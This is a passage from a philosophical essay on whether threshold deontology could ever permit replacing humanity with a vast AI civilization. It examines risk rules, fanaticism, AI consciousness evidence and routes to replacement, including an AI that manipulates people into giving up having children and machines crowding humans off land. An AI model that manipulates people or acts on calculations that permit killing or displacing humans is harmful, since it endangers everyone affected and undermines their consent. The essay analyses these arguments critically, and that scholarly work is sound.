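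The blood example supports Thomson less than it seems to, because the Red Cross can usually find another donor. Suppose only one man's blood could save a dying child, and taking a pint would hurt him no more than a kick in the shin. Thomson allows kicking someone in the shin to save four lives, and says the thesis is consistent with causing someone pain to save even one. So her theory leaves room for taking the blood. The victim in the bomb case is protected by how much he would lose, and the analogy with volunteering adds little.

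Thomson's view has the same main disadvantage as absolutism, since it forbids Janik to kill the bystander even to save a million people. It seems to handle the engineer's case better, though. Killing him to stop the automated system would take only a few minutes of his life, so his claim would not be very stringent, and saving even one other person's whole life might justify infringing it. But this reasoning also weakens the claims of anyone who is about to die, which the German constitutional court refused to do in the case of the hijacked planes. Successionists who believe that humanity will soon end anyway could then say that our claims are weak.

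This problem comes from measuring a right's strength by the harm of infringing it. Johnson refers readers to Samantha Brennan on where thresholds might lie. Brennan wrote about the strength of rights in two 1995 papers, *Thresholds for Rights* and *How Is the Strength of a Right Determined? Assessing the Harm View*. The name "harm view" fits Thomson's account of stringency well. A threshold deontologist could keep a ratio rule and reject that account, for instance by holding that everyone's right not to be killed is equally strong.

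Thomson accepts the High-Threshold Thesis but calls it very strong and does not rely on it in her later arguments. She insists that anyone who rejects it needs some other limit on how benefits are distributed, because it is wrong on any view to kill a person to save billions from a minor headache. One possible limit is partial aggregation, which Liao and Lim (2024) call limited aggregation in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*.

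### A whole life for each mind

Unlike partial aggregation, the High-Threshold Thesis does not let whole lives add up. Under the thesis, if giving one mind a life does not justify killing one person, neither does giving lives to 10^30 minds.

But suppose all of the value belonged to one mind, such as the godlike machine that de Garis imagines, so that nobody had to add up gains to different individuals. Thomson would then have to say that *no* possible gain to one individual could justify killing another. That is easy to believe about human beings, who have at most a human lifetime to gain. It is less obvious about a mind that could live for ten million centuries, and the ban on adding across people doesn't support the claim. One could reply, in the spirit of the German court, that a longer life does not deserve more protection than a shorter one.

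Thomson's account of benefits suggests a different defence. The gains in the Tradeoff Idea have to be good *for* someone, and in her usage an event would have been good for a person only if something bad happens to that person when it doesn't occur. If a piano is falling towards someone's head, it is good for him if it misses and bad for him if it hits. If a mind is never created, nothing bad happens to it, because it doesn't exist. So in Thomson's sense, creating it would not have been good for it, and the whole civilization would provide no gain to set against our claims. This is only her choice of usage, so it won't persuade anyone who already thinks that existence is a benefit. But it shows that a theory of rights can exclude forgone goods through its account of what a benefit is, without a special exception for AI.

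Minds that already exist can certainly gain from being saved, but Thomson argues that they would not have a claim to it. Her argument uses Alfred, one of the surgeon's five patients, who needs a new heart:

1. Suppose Alfred has a claim that the surgeon save his life.
2. Dying would be as bad for Alfred as for the healthy patient, so Alfred's claim is as stringent as the healthy patient's claim not to be killed.
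3. When two equally stringent claims conflict, one may toss a coin. A driver whose brakes fail, and who must hit one of two people, may decide this way.
4. The surgeon may not toss a coin to decide whether to kill the healthy patient for his heart.
5. So Alfred has no claim that the surgeon save him.

By the same reasoning, minds that will die without our electricity have no claim that anyone kill us to provide it. The second step is the weakest. A critic could say that Alfred has a claim to be saved, but a weaker one than a claim not to be killed, even though death would be equally bad for both men. She would have to deny that the harm of infringing a claim determines how stringent the claim is. Either way, the machines' need would not make their lives count as much as ours in deciding whether to kill us.

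### Destroying a whole group

The argument for a ratio rule assumes that killing many people is equivalent to a series of separate killings. But killing everyone alive in a single day seems much worse than 8 billion murders spread over ten thousand years while humanity continues, even though the number of victims is the same. If it is worse, multiplying a threshold for one killing by 8 billion makes the threshold for replacement too low.

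One obvious difference is that the second case deprives humanity of its future. But a threshold deontologist who refuses to count unborn machines among the stakes can't fairly count unborn humans as part of the wrong. Grief doesn't explain the difference either. If we counted only survivors' suffering, the separate murders would be worse, because they leave billions of mourners and killing everyone leaves none.

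A better explanation is that each victim loses more. A teacher who is murdered may leave children who grow up, friends who remember her and pupils who carry on her work. If everybody dies with her, she loses all of that too. Thomson holds that something can be bad for a person who never finds out about it, and that a claim is more stringent the worse its infringement would be for the holder. So if the killing of everyone is treated as one act, each victim's claim against it seems stronger than her claim against an ordinary murder. Counting the children's deaths as part of the wrong done to their mother, as well as wrongs to the children, is not double counting, because her loss is different from theirs.

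This gives a threshold deontologist a reason to raise the threshold, though not very far, without supposing that humanity has rights of its own. If the teacher's additional losses made killing her twice as serious, a ratio threshold of 1,000 lives might become 2,000, and the number of lives needed to justify killing everyone would rise from 8 trillion to 16 trillion. Even if those losses made killing her a thousand times as serious, 8 × 10^15 lives would be enough, far fewer than 10^30. The increase would matter only if the number of existing minds in danger were close to the original threshold.

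Many people think destroying a group is a further wrong, apart from what its members lose. International law treats genocide as a separate crime, which the Genocide Convention of 1948 defines by the intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "as such". Killing everyone would destroy every group of this kind. But the killer in the test case might have nothing against any of them. He wants the land and the power, and would have left us alone if we had lived somewhere else. If the special wrong of genocide lies in hostility towards a group, an indifferent killer does not commit it.

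Perhaps the wrong is instead the loss of languages, religions and ways of life, which would be real whatever the killer's motives were. But if that loss matters because these things are valuable, a defender of replacement can answer that the machines will have far more cultures than we do, and we are back to comparing amounts of value. To avoid that comparison, an opponent of replacement would have to say that a group has a right to exist. An AI civilization that nobody has built could not have such a right, so there would be no equivalent right to weigh against ours.

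A group's right to exist would also need a threshold. Otherwise it would lead to Sandin's absurd case, in which we kill a far larger number of scattered people to save a small community. A right limited in this way would raise the threshold for killing everyone, but probably not by an astronomical amount. If 50 billion artificial minds already existed, they might also be a community with a right to survive. That right would presumably forbid us to destroy them, but it would not entitle them to our deaths, just as Alfred's need for a heart does not entitle him to the healthy patient's heart.

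## Setting the threshold by probability

In the test case, the killer will certainly cause 8 billion deaths, but he can't know that the machines will be conscious, that their lives will go well or that their civilization will last. If he is wrong about any of these, he will have killed everyone for nothing. So far, S has stood for value that an act would definitely secure, but a threshold deontologist also needs a rule for value that an act might secure.

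### Three rules for an uncertain benefit

Orthodox decision theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* introduces the idea with Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor treating a man's minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Jill knows that drug A isn't the best of the three, but she should obviously prescribe it, because a complete cure isn't worth an even chance of killing him.

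Probability and seriousness therefore both matter, and a threshold deontologist could combine them in several ways:

- **Expected stakes:** the value at stake, multiplied by the probability that the act secures it, must reach the threshold.
- **Near-certainty:** the value must reach the threshold, and the act must be nearly certain to secure it.
- **Ignoring small chances:** the expected stakes must reach the threshold, but any chance below some cut-off counts as zero.

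Suppose for now that lives that would otherwise never begin do count. The civilization would contain 10^30 of them. At a threshold of a million lives per victim, it would take 8 × 10^15 lives to justify killing 8 billion people. In the table, near-certainty means 99 per cent, and the cut-off for small chances is one in a million.

| Chance that the killing secures the civilization | Expected lives | Expected stakes | Near-certainty | Ignoring small chances |
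|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 per cent | about 10^30 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 1 per cent | 10^28 | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| One in a trillion | 10^18 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One in 10^15 | 10^15 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

With a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, the expected stakes are still 125 times the threshold. The expected-stakes rule forbids the killing only when the probability falls below about 8 × 10^−15, or one in 125 trillion. It would permit the killing even if the civilization would appear only if a fair coin landed heads 46 times in a row, but not 47 times. With the 10^54 lives of Newberry's largest estimate, it would permit the killing even if success required 126 heads in a row.

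The probability in these calculations has to be the amount by which the killing raises the civilization's chance of appearing. If that chance is 30 per cent anyway and 31 per cent if everyone dies, only one percentage point counts, though that is more than enough to meet the threshold under the expected-stakes rule.

The rule is hard to accept even when every life at stake belongs to someone now alive. At a threshold of a million lives, it lets Janik kill a bystander for a one in 8,000 chance of saving all 8 billion of us. The killing would almost certainly save no one, and the bystander could fairly complain that Janik had gambled with a life that wasn't his.

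The near-certainty rule answers this complaint, but it is too strict. Suppose killing the engineer has only an even chance of stopping the automated system that is about to kill everyone. The rule forbids killing him, although he will die anyway if the system isn't stopped and the expected gain is about 4 billion lives. A threshold deontologist could take a middle position and require both high enough expected stakes and a probability of at least, say, one in ten. That would permit killing the engineer and forbid killing everyone for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the civilization. It would also permit killing everyone once that chance reached one in ten, if lives that never begin count.

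### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of an enormous good outweigh any ordinary good we could be sure of. The expected-stakes rule is fanatical because a large enough civilization can make up for any improbability. Anyone could therefore use the rule to justify a killing by imagining a larger civilization.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) that every alternative to fanaticism has an unpleasant consequence. To adapt their argument to the test case, we can start with a machine that is certain to create just enough happy minds to reach the threshold. A second machine would create ten times as many with a probability of 99.9 per cent, which seems a better prospect. A third would create a hundred times as many as the first, with 99.9 per cent of the second machine's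 probability, and that seems better still. After about 27,600 such steps, the probability is one in a trillion.

Someone who prefers the later machine at every step ends up preferring a one-in-a-trillion chance to a certainty, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Stopping at some step is timid, because it means turning down a gain, however large, to avoid a slightly higher risk of getting nothing. The only other option is to deny that *better than* is transitive.

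This is a serious problem for theories of value, but it doesn't commit a deontologist to killing anyone. The paradox is about which prospects are better, and Mogensen's case of the woman on the track suggests that our obligations need not follow such a chain. A deontologist can therefore agree that each machine is a better prospect than the last and deny that anyone may kill for the final one. The deontologist still has to say where along the chain the permission to kill ends. The permission more plausibly fades out over a vague range of probabilities than ends at one step.

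Ignoring small chances has wider drawbacks, because small chances of terrible things are often worth worrying about. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that this strategy solves many stubborn problems, including the one tiny risks create for absolutists. But a one in ten million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a company that ignored it to save the price of a better lock would be acting appallingly.

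The strategy also depends on how we describe the possibilities. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar imagines a firefighter who is about to start a controlled burn and is allowed to ignore any possibility less than one per cent likely. The firefighter thinks the weather might worsen, but can divide this possibility into many smaller ones, with the wind rising by slightly different amounts, until each is unlikely enough to ignore. A company could do the same by listing a thousand different ways its AI system could kill everyone.

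One could answer that the firefighter should add up the chances of every bad outcome before applying the cut-off. He then can't ignore the weather, but this doesn't help when many people each take a risk just below the cut-off. A threshold deontologist would do better to ignore small chances only when someone offers them as a reason to kill. Then the company has to count the risk that it kills everyone, but the killer in the test case can't justify the killing by a one-in-a-trillion hope.

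### When the deaths are uncertain too

Companies that build AI don't plan to kill 8 billion people, but they might pursue a project that they expect to be safe and that has a one per cent chance of killing everyone. A deontologist has to decide whether imposing that risk infringes anyone's rights.

The question is hardest for absolutists, as Smith and Jackson (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can stop him only by shooting him. We don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, we may shoot. If he has no idea what he is about to do, he is innocent, and the absolutists they have in mind say that we may not.

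Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the absolutist's options:

- **Forbid any risk.** An act is wrong if there is any chance at all that it breaks an absolute rule. This would rule out punishing criminals, since no verdict is completely certain, and it would rule out nearly all research on AI.
- **Forbid only certainty.** An act is wrong only if it is certain to break the rule. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply, and even the killer in the test case could point out that his weapon might fail.
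- **Set a risk threshold.** An act is wrong if the chance that it breaks the rule is above some level, such as 10 per cent. Below that level, good enough consequences can justify it.

The last option has a problem when risks add up, which philosophers call the agglomeration problem. Suppose two skiers are each about to start a separate avalanche, and each has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. Under this option, we may shoot either one, whatever we do about the other. But if we shoot both, the chance that we kill an innocent person is about 17 per cent, which is too high to permit shooting both. Huemer thinks this violates the obvious principle that two right acts can't add up to a wrong one if they don't affect each other.

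One could apply the limit to the total risk of everything a person does, so that someone who shoots one skier uses up most of the risk she is allowed. Huemer replies that this would make criminal justice impossible, because a country that holds millions of trials will almost certainly punish someone innocent, however careful each trial is. If only a person's own past risks count, a juror who has already convicted one defendant whose guilt was uncertain would need stronger evidence to convict again than a first-time juror in the same trial.

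The same difficulty arises for AI. If a thousand projects each carry a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. Each company might stay well below any plausible limit, and humanity would still probably not survive. If we count the risks that others take, whether a company may run its next experiment depends on what its competitors have already done. That seems odd for a jury but is much less odd here, because all the projects endanger the same people.

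In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the risk threshold by asking what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the risk that we wrongly kill *him*. Nobody is both skiers, so nobody can object to the combined risk. A court system may therefore be permissible even though it will certainly punish someone innocent, as long as no particular defendant faces too high a risk of wrongful punishment.

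Their reply rules out the test case, since everyone faces certain death, but it does much less to rule out replacement by lottery. Suppose nobody may impose more than a 10 per cent risk of death on anyone, and a machine would kill a randomly chosen tenth of humanity. Each person's risk would be exactly 10 per cent, so a good enough result could justify killing 800 million people. Huemer makes this objection with a soldier who can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or let a computer choose one of ten cities to destroy, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If each person's risk is all that matters, he has to destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent.

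*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) gives an even simpler counterexample. A driver who wants new running shoes learns that starting his car will release a virus that will almost certainly kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is only one in 7 billion, less than the risk he imposes on a passenger by driving normally. But he obviously may not start the car to go and buy the shoes. If someone dies, the driver will have wronged that person, and he can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know who it would be.

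Huemer notes that threshold deontologists can handle risk more easily. If killing someone counts as heavily as a million deaths, a one per cent chance of killing him can count as heavily as 10,000 deaths. Risks then add up in the ordinary way, without a special limit. For a project with a one per cent chance of killing everyone, the threshold would be 8 × 10^13 lives instead of 8 × 10^15. But if threshold deontologists multiply the harm by its probability, consistency seems to require them to multiply the benefit by its probability too, which is the expected-stakes rule.

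### Lazar on weighing reasons under risk

Lazar accepts the multiplication and thinks deontologists can adopt most of decision theory if they compare the strength of moral reasons instead of the goodness of outcomes. He says we should rank our reasons and then multiply the strength of each by its probability. The strength of a reason includes the deontologist's special concern with what he himself does, as in Amartya Sen's weighted form of consequentialism.

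Decision theory usually requires us to choose the best option, which would leave no room for the freedom that deontologists want. Lazar, like Joshua Gert, therefore distinguishes reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only justify it. One of Lazar's rules permits an act if all the reasons for it together outweigh the requiring reasons against it, when both sides are weighted by probability.

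In the test case, the reasons against killing are 8 billion certain deaths. If each possible happy life supplies even a weak justifying reason, and such reasons add up, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^30 lives outweighs those deaths, as it does under the expected-stakes rule. Under an alternative rule of Lazar's, we needn't choose the best option if it would require an unreasonable sacrifice from us. The killer would then be permitted to refuse, because he would die with everyone else, unless the stakes made even that sacrifice reasonable. But under either rule, only the weights given to the reasons could make the killing impermissible. If possible lives supply no reason to kill, their probability doesn't matter.

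Lazar suggests that we should perhaps be more cautious when the worst possible result is very bad. In the test case, that result is a dead planet with no machines that feel anything. He also thinks an act is more wrongful the more confident the agent is that it will wrong someone, because it shows more disrespect. On that view, killing a person for certain is worse than imposing a one per cent risk of death on each of a hundred people. Both ideas would raise the threshold for the test case, but they would have to raise it more than a hundredfold to forbid killing everyone for a one-in-a-trillion chance.

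Risk also weakens limits on aggregation, as Lazar admits. If a patient will certainly die without our help, we may think that no number of headaches can compete with his claim. But if he might survive anyway, the headaches count in the possible situations where he doesn't need our help. The machines mentioned earlier would each gain about a second and a half from our sunlight. If taking it had only a one per cent chance of killing us, then in the other 99 per cent of cases nothing would stop their small gains from adding up. Lazar develops fixes elsewhere but concedes that they are complicated.

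### Lee-Stronach on good that comes from wrongdoing

Lee-Stronach defends absolutism in *Morality, Uncertainty* by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing certain wrongs. His main example is a society that can secure its future happiness by torturing a child, or by running a risk of doing so. Most attempts to handle the risk assume that the happiness has the same value whether or not anyone tortures a child for it, which Lee-Stronach denies.

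He proves that an absolutist who judges each act only by its own level of risk can't meet several reasonable requirements at once. For instance, such an absolutist can't always favour the less wrongful of two acts that are otherwise equally good. But two other kinds of theory can meet these requirements.

The stricter kind ranks acts by how much wrong we should expect them to involve, and considers their good results only to break ties. It forbids the killing in the test case whatever the civilization's size or probability. But exact ties are rare. If building a hospital raises the chance of wronging someone by one in 10^20 compared with leaving the land empty, the theory seems to require us to leave it empty, however many patients the hospital would save.

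The milder kind lets good results count, but when they conflict with doing right, their total value can approach a limit and never reach it. Suppose the limit is 90 and the wrong of killing everyone counts as 100. Killing everyone to create a new civilization is then wrong even if the civilization is certain to appear. If the chance of success is one in a trillion, the good counts for less than a ten-billionth on this scale. A larger civilization can't make up for the low chance, so there is no need to ignore small chances or set a probability threshold of 99 per cent.

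That is an attractive result, but the theory is much weaker when the deaths are uncertain too. If a project has a one per cent chance of killing everyone, the wrong counts as 1, and a large enough civilization would justify the project if its chance of appearing were a little over 1.1 per cent. A theory that absolutely forbids killing us would therefore let someone risk all our lives for a civilization that probably won't appear. A threshold deontologist who borrowed the idea would also have to set the limit higher than the wrong of one killing, or Janik wouldn't be allowed to stop the bomb. The higher limit would have the same problems as a cap on the stakes, which protected humanity but not the man lying in the road.

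### Tenenbaum's alternative to multiplication

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should not multiply by probability, because moral rules apply to kinds of act and the level of risk affects what kind of act someone performs. Killing a person, seriously endangering him and exposing him to a trivial risk are different kinds of act under different rules, though the lines between them are vague. On his view, one may seriously endanger a person only to secure a very significant good, but may impose trivial risks for small goods.

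What someone can do intentionally also depends on what he knows. If a man promised to buy his wife something and has completely forgotten what, he can't keep the promise by buying the most likely thing. He can only buy it in the hope of keeping the promise. Similarly, the killer in the test case knows that he is killing 8 billion people but doesn't know that he is creating a happy civilization. He is killing everyone in the hope of creating one, which is a very different thing to justify.

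This gives the near-certainty rule a rationale it otherwise lacks, and another of Tenenbaum's examples strengthens that rationale. A man charges children to pet his llama, Larry, and he knows that Larry doesn't spit. Then he learns that the next child has an allergy so severe that llama spit would leave her in agony for life. He has no new evidence about Larry, but it no longer seems right to say that he *knows* the child is safe. If higher stakes, such as harm to more people, demand better evidence, then evidence good enough for buying a computer may be nowhere near good enough for killing everyone to make room for it.

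Tenenbaum also has a better answer to the thousand AI projects. He accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each is permissible by itself, because committing oneself to the series is a further act. He imagines an employee who brings his dog to the office, where an unknown colleague has a severe dog allergy. The only danger is that the dog and the colleague get stuck together in a lift, which is very unlikely on any one trip. The employee then takes a job operating the lift and keeps the dog with him all day. His policy of bringing the dog is now more dangerous, although each trip is as safe as before. A company could likewise be wrong to run a thousand experiments that would each be acceptable alone.

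Tenenbaum's theory leaves a lot to judgment. If killing the engineer has only an even chance of working, his killer would be acting on a hope, as would someone who killed everyone for the sake of a speculative civilization. If the first is permissible and the second is not, there must be a rule that distinguishes them, and Tenenbaum doesn't supply one. Such a rule would probably have to depend on how likely the good result is and whether anyone would suffer a loss without it.

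### How people judge risky harm and risky rescue

Ryazanov and colleagues tested whether ordinary people multiply in this way. They used the story in which Bob can destroy a missile with a rocket that will kill bystanders. They varied the probabilities but kept the *expected ratio* fixed, which is the expected number of people saved divided by the expected number killed. For example, killing one person to save five has the same expected ratio as imposing a one per cent chance of death on a group of 100 to save five.

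In study 3, the rescue was certain and the harm was only a risk. The researchers kept 616 of 706 recruits, each of whom rated one version from −5 to 5. In study 4, the bystanders' deaths were certain, but the missile might have missed the other group anyway. The researchers kept 603 of 697 recruits. Both studies used expected ratios of 1.25, 2 and 5.

| Probability of the uncertain event | Mean rating when the harm was risky | Mean rating when the rescue was risky |
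|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2.18 | −0.41 |
| 10 per cent | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| 20 per cent | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| 50 per cent | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| 100 per cent | 2.00 | 2.62 |

When the harm was risky, its probability made no significant difference. The share of participants in favour of acting rose with the expected ratio, from 72 per cent at a ratio of 1.25 to 88 per cent at a ratio of 5. When the rescue was risky, both the expected ratio and the probability mattered. Only 40 per cent would act when the missile had a one per cent chance of hitting the group, compared with 84 per cent when it was certain to hit, although the expected number of lives saved was the same.

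Ryazanov and colleagues note that people often avoid risk when they stand to gain something, so the result might reflect a general habit rather than a moral judgment. They also suggest a deontological explanation. Our duty not to kill is strict, but we have some freedom in how we help others, so we may choose to save a few people for certain rather than give many people a small chance. This explanation fits the near-certainty rule fairly well, though participants' responses changed gradually with probability rather than sharply at 99 per cent.

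Part of the difference between the columns may be noise, because the mean ratings were 2.00 and 2.62 even when every probability was 100 per cent and the two studies described the same choices. But noise can't explain a gap as large as the one at one per cent. A more important limitation is that the uncertainty in study 4 was about whether people needed saving, not whether Bob's rocket would work, and no probability was lower than one per cent. Still, if people reason about replacement as they did about Bob, they should object most to the test case, which combines certain killing with an unlikely benefit. They might be much more tolerant of a company that offers a certain benefit with a small chance of killing everyone, even if the expected number of deaths is very high.

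### What has to be true for the civilization to have value

The probability that the killing succeeds is the probability that four conditions all hold. The machines must be conscious, or have welfare for some other reason. Their lives must go well. The civilization must last long enough to contain 10^30 of them. And whether all of this happens must depend on the killing. If each condition had a one in a thousand chance, given the others, the combined probability would be one in a trillion, and the expected-stakes rule would still permit the killing. To be 99 per cent sure that the killing would succeed, someone would have to be about 99.75 per cent sure of each condition, given the others.

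In surveys, the typical expert is not close to that level of confidence about AI consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports a survey of 582 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, a 70 per cent chance that they would exist by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance that they would never exist. The median member of the American public gave a 25 per cent chance that they would never exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), by Caviola and Bradford Saad, reports a survey of 67 experts from several fields. The median answers were 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle, 20 per cent that they will exist by 2030 and 65 per cent that they will exist by 2100. People who study digital minds may be unusually inclined to believe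 in them, so the second survey is probably less representative.

Direct evidence from present systems is harder to interpret. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns representing concepts into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model correctly reported the inserted concept in about a fifth of trials. This suggests that models have limited access to their own states, but a system could have such access without feeling anything, and Lindsey doesn't claim otherwise. In January 2026, Rethink Priorities published the first results of its Digital Consciousness Model, which combines evidence from many competing theories. The results weigh against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. They weigh much more strongly against consciousness in a simple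 chatbot from the 1960s.

This evidence doesn't settle whether the right functional organization is enough for consciousness. Shiller's argument for replacement assumes that it is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may instead depend on being alive, in which case a machine could behave exactly as we do and have no experiences. Better tests of behaviour can't resolve this, because both sides expect the machine to behave the same way. If the minds in a civilization all have the same design, they are probably all conscious or all not, so having 10^30 of them doesn't make it any more likely that some of the value is real.

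Even a much shorter-lived civilization would exceed the threshold. If Newberry's civilization of 10^23 minds had a one per cent chance of collapsing each century, it would last about a hundred centuries on average instead of ten million, and contain 10^25 lives. That is a hundred-thousandth of the original number, but still more than a billion times the threshold.

Whether the lives would go well matters much more, because conscious machines could suffer. Their makers might, for example, train them to want things they never get. A civilization of 10^30 miserable minds would be the worst thing that ever happened. If a miserable civilization would be as bad as a happy one would be good, the expected stakes depend on the difference between the chance that the killing brings about a happy civilization and the chance that it brings about a miserable one. The same difference has to be calculated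 for the case where humanity survives, since humanity might also create either civilization. If sparing us makes a happy digital civilization even slightly more likely, because people could notice mistakes in its design, the killing lowers the expected number of happy lives.

A defender of the expected-stakes rule would therefore have to show that the first chance exceeds the others by at least 8 × 10^−15. Nobody can estimate any of these probabilities to within a few percentage points, let alone to the fifteenth decimal place. In practice, whether the rule permitted killing everyone would depend on who was guessing the probabilities.

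## Which forms of replacement infringe rights, and whether any is necessary

Machines could replace humanity without a massacre. Someone could sterilize us or take risks with our lives. People could also gradually lose their work and political power, or stop having children. Some of these would infringe a serious right, but others would infringe none, so for those it doesn't matter where the threshold lies.

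On a sliding threshold, a lesser wrong can be justified by saving fewer lives. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that killing one person requires saving a million lives and forcing one person to move requires saving five. The figure for sterilizing one person, 100,000 lives, is a guess set at a tenth of the figure for killing.

| Form of replacement | Right at issue | Lives needed per person | Lives needed for 8 billion people |
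|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Not to be killed | 1,000,000 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Forced sterilization | Control over one's body and reproduction | 100,000 | 8 × 10^14 |
| A 1 per cent risk of extinction, for the sake of others | Not to be put in serious danger | 10,000 | 8 × 10^13 |
| Eviction from homes and land | Home and property | 5 | 4 × 10^10 |
| Losing work to better workers | None | No threshold | No threshold |
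| Voluntary childlessness | None | No threshold | No threshold |

If lives that never begin counted as losses, 10^30 of them would exceed every threshold in the table. But creating an AI civilization doesn't meet any of those thresholds if only losses to existing individuals count.

### Killing and sterilization

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* distinguishes two justifications for killing. The first applies to a murderous attacker, who in the circumstances has no right not to be killed by his victim and so can't complain or claim compensation. The second applies to an innocent person whose death is the lesser evil. He keeps his right not to be killed, even though the greater good overrides it. Living humans have attacked nobody, so anyone who defends killing them in the test case needs the second justification. Some philosophers think innocent people may fight back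 even when killing them is justified in this way. If so, 8 billion people could permissibly resist a permissible killing, and whoever planned it would have to count the harm done in the fighting.

Suppose someone instead released the virus from the earlier case, which painlessly makes everyone infertile. Everybody alive could live to old age, and humanity would be gone in about a century. Releasing the virus would infringe each person's right over her own body and the right to reproductive autonomy that Shiller allows for. Still, this would be a lesser wrong than killing everyone, and the victims would be alive to receive some compensation.

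### A risk that nobody agreed to

A project with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone puts each of us in serious danger. Drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, but the danger is far smaller, and pedestrians benefit from living in a society with traffic.

An AI project might also benefit the people it endangers. If an asteroid had an even chance of killing everyone, and a machine could deflect it but had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, we should probably switch the machine on. The expected number of people saved is only about 50 times the expected number killed, far short of a threshold of a million lives saved per death. But such a threshold wouldn't apply here, because it is for sacrificing some people to save others, and the machine improves everyone's chance of survival. Likewise, a doctor may perform a dangerous operation on an unconscious patient who would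 otherwise die, because the patient would almost certainly want it.

Except in an emergency, the doctor must ask the patient before operating, and may not operate if the patient refuses, however good the odds. A company that offered to cure every disease at a 1 per cent risk of extinction could not ask 8 billion people, and some would certainly refuse. Its customers have agreed only to pay for a product, and everyone else has agreed to nothing. A government might accept the risk on behalf of its own citizens, but people in other countries would face the same danger without a vote. If the company ran the risk to create better minds than ours, it couldn't claim to be acting for our benefit, so the full threshold would apply.

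### Losing power and livelihood

*Why Should We Build Artificial People* (Balistreri 2024) describes a slower route to replacement. As machines become more capable and gain the same legal rights as people, humans may be shut out of the most important social roles. Humans may even want machines to take over government, medicine and research, because machines would do them better. Humans may then struggle to find work.

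Losing a job to a better worker infringes no right, just as a shopkeeper has no right to keep customers who prefer the shop next door. Rights become relevant when people can no longer support themselves. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. If digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. The digital minds would also be an overwhelming majority of voters and would control taxes and property law.

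A machine-dominated government that seized people's farms would plainly infringe their rights. But if machines outbid humans for land and energy until no human could afford food, each sale would be legal, and one might say that the machines had only failed to help us. A theory that forbids harming people but requires little help could then permit much the same result as the test case.

If AIs replaced humans through economic competition, they would probably have to do more than fail to help them. Keeping 8 billion hungry people off farmland would take fences and police, and using force to keep someone from food she needs is closer to killing her than to taking her customers. The threshold for justifying it should therefore be near the threshold for justifying killing. We can also judge the policy as a whole. People who set up an economy knowing that it will end in starvation can't excuse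 themselves by pointing out that every transaction was voluntary.

### Childlessness by choice

Shiller's own proposal relies on people choosing to raise artificial children or to have fewer natural ones. Nobody has a right that other people have children, and children who are never conceived have no rights to infringe. Constraints limit what people may do to others without their consent, so if everyone freely chose this, humanity would end without any infringement, and no threshold question would arise. The choice might still be a terrible mistake, for instance if the artificial children turned out to feel nothing.

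Complete agreement to stop having children is very unlikely. If 99 per cent of people agreed, 80 million would not, and their descendants could fill the Earth again within a few centuries. Someone would have to sterilize or kill the dissenters to end humanity. Shiller's proposal allows for keeping a token number of humans, so the dissenters could be left alone.

Even people who seem to agree to replacement may not have chosen it freely. Balistreri thinks parents should only make sure that a child can expect a good enough life. He rejects the stricter duty to have the happiest child they can, which would favour artificial children. But if machines had pushed humans to the margins of society, a human child might not be able to expect a good enough life, and he concludes that we could then legitimately expect people to have artificial children instead. A couple who stay childless for this reason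 are acting responsibly, but whoever made their society unfit for children can't cite their decision as evidence that humans agreed to be replaced.

Persuasion is another problem. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that powerful AI systems might be able to persuade humans easily, and that new neurological technology could change our motives directly. Someone might accept such a change without foreseeing its drawbacks, then not want to reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest stricter standards of informed consent and limits on people's exposure to extremely persuasive systems.

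They warn that a company could engineer an AI's consent by designing it to agree to its own exploitation. Human consent could be engineered too. If a machine exploited our psychological weaknesses to make us all stop wanting children, our agreement would show only that it was good at manipulation. That would be much closer to releasing the virus than to Shiller's proposal. If the machine gave us true information, good arguments, and time to think, it would infringe no rights.

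### The necessity condition

Reaching a threshold isn't enough to justify an infringement. If Janik could stop the bomb by cutting a wire, he would have no business killing the bystander, even with 10,001 lives at stake. Most accounts of justified harm include a condition of this kind:

*An infringement is justified only if no less harmful act would secure enough of the good.*

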